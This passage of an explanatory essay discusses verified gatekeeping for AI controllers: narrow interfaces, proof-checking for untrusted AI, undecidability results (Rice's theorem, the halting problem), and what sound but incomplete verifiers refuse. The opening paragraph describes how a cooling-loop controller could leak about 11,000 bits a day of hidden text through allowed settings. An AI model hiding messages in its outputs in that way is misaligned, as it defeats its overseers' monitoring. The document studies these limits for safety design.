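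A narrow controller reduces all of these risks. The network in the cooling loop performs a fixed list of multiplications and additions, none of which opens a file or sends a message. Its output goes to a cooler, not to a person it could persuade. Suppose it chooses one of 201 settings between −1 and 1 every minute. That is less than 8 bits a minute, but about 11,000 bits a day, which is enough for a long paragraph of text if somebody knew how to read it in the log. The certificate wouldn't prevent this, because every setting is allowed. A narrow interface therefore makes the channel smaller but doesn't close it, though the risk seems remote for a cooling system.

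This excludes most of what people now use AI for. An AI research assistant or medical adviser, for example, is useful because people read its answers and change what they do. Dalrymple accepted much of this loss in the original plan, counting just over 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's economic value as a good result.

Mathematics is a partial exception. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can write down the statement, let an untrusted AI search for a proof, and look only at whether the checker accepts it. Seeing only that result gives the AI little opportunity to persuade them of anything else. But they also miss the explanation, which mathematicians often want more than the answer. The method also doesn't work for questions such as whether medical advice is good, because no checker exists for them.

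### What no algorithm can decide

Two papers from 2026 argue that gatekeeping has limits that engineering cannot remove. Both build on Rice's theorem of 1953. By that theorem, if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Franco and Gershenson apply the theorem directly. They call a program dangerous if it behaves exactly like some known dangerous program, even if its code is different. The theorem then implies that no algorithm can block every dangerous program while letting all the others through.

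Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a gatekeeper can confirm when every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. The argument goes through the halting problem. Take any computation C, and write a program that runs C and performs a forbidden act if C ever finishes. Then

$$\text{the program is safe} \iff C \text{ never finishes}$$

A gatekeeper that could confirm that every safe program is safe could therefore also identify every computation that runs forever. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules that out. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared.

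When a rule prohibits an act, the limit applies only to confirming compliance. Anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see the forbidden act, so every violation can in principle be confirmed. If the rule is instead that a program's public output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request, no procedure can confirm all the violations, and none can confirm all the compliant programs.

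Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given gatekeeper can't approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. If the gatekeeper is sound, no such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and perform the act. So the search never ends and the program never does harm. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking program.

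These theorems assume programs with unlimited time and memory, so they don't cover a small network that does a fixed number of sums or, strictly speaking, any real computer. Checking a program with limited resources can still be impractical. If an agent remembers its last 100 observations, each a 0 or a 1, a verifier that can only run the agent may have to try about 10³⁰ situations. Reading the agent's code doesn't remove the difficulty. Franco and Gershenson prove that the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for those. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program with a time limit must sometimes run for about as long as the limit.

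### What the refusals cost

A gatekeeper doesn't have to sort every program, because it may refuse whatever comes without a proof. Pérez-Acle makes this reply precise. Let P be all the safe programs, O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to let in, and A the ones that it does let in. It does its job if

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

The theorems rule out a checkable A that equals P, but they allow a smaller one. The Linux kernel already takes this approach with small extension programs in a format called eBPF. Its verifier accepts the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

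Neither paper measures how many useful policies a gatekeeper would refuse, but Pérez-Acle tested artificial programs. Sound methods could determine whether a program ever performs a forbidden act for 98.2% of the 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. For the rule about secrets, they could decide only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. In small finite models, a cruder test, which admitted only models containing no forbidden act anywhere, accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

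Random programs are a poor guide to useful ones, because an engineer can rewrite a program that fails. To enforce a simple prohibition, the engineer can put any program inside a filter that blocks the forbidden act. The combination is easy to prove safe, and if the original program was already safe, the filter never does anything. To protect a secret, the engineer can give the program a made-up one instead, which leaves a compliant program's public output unchanged. No such method works for the rule that a program must eventually answer, because a filter that cuts off slow programs will also cut off some that were about to answer. But a grid controller that takes a week to respond would be useless even if it did eventually answer. So the impossibility theorems by themselves seem to limit a gatekeeper very little.

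The filter has to recognise a forbidden act when it comes up. It can do this for a rule like "never open this valve", but not for "never take an action that leads to a blackout ten minutes later", because the command that causes the blackout looks like any other. To block that command, the filter needs a model of the grid and a backup, as any run-time check does, so a useful policy can still fail if either isn't good enough.
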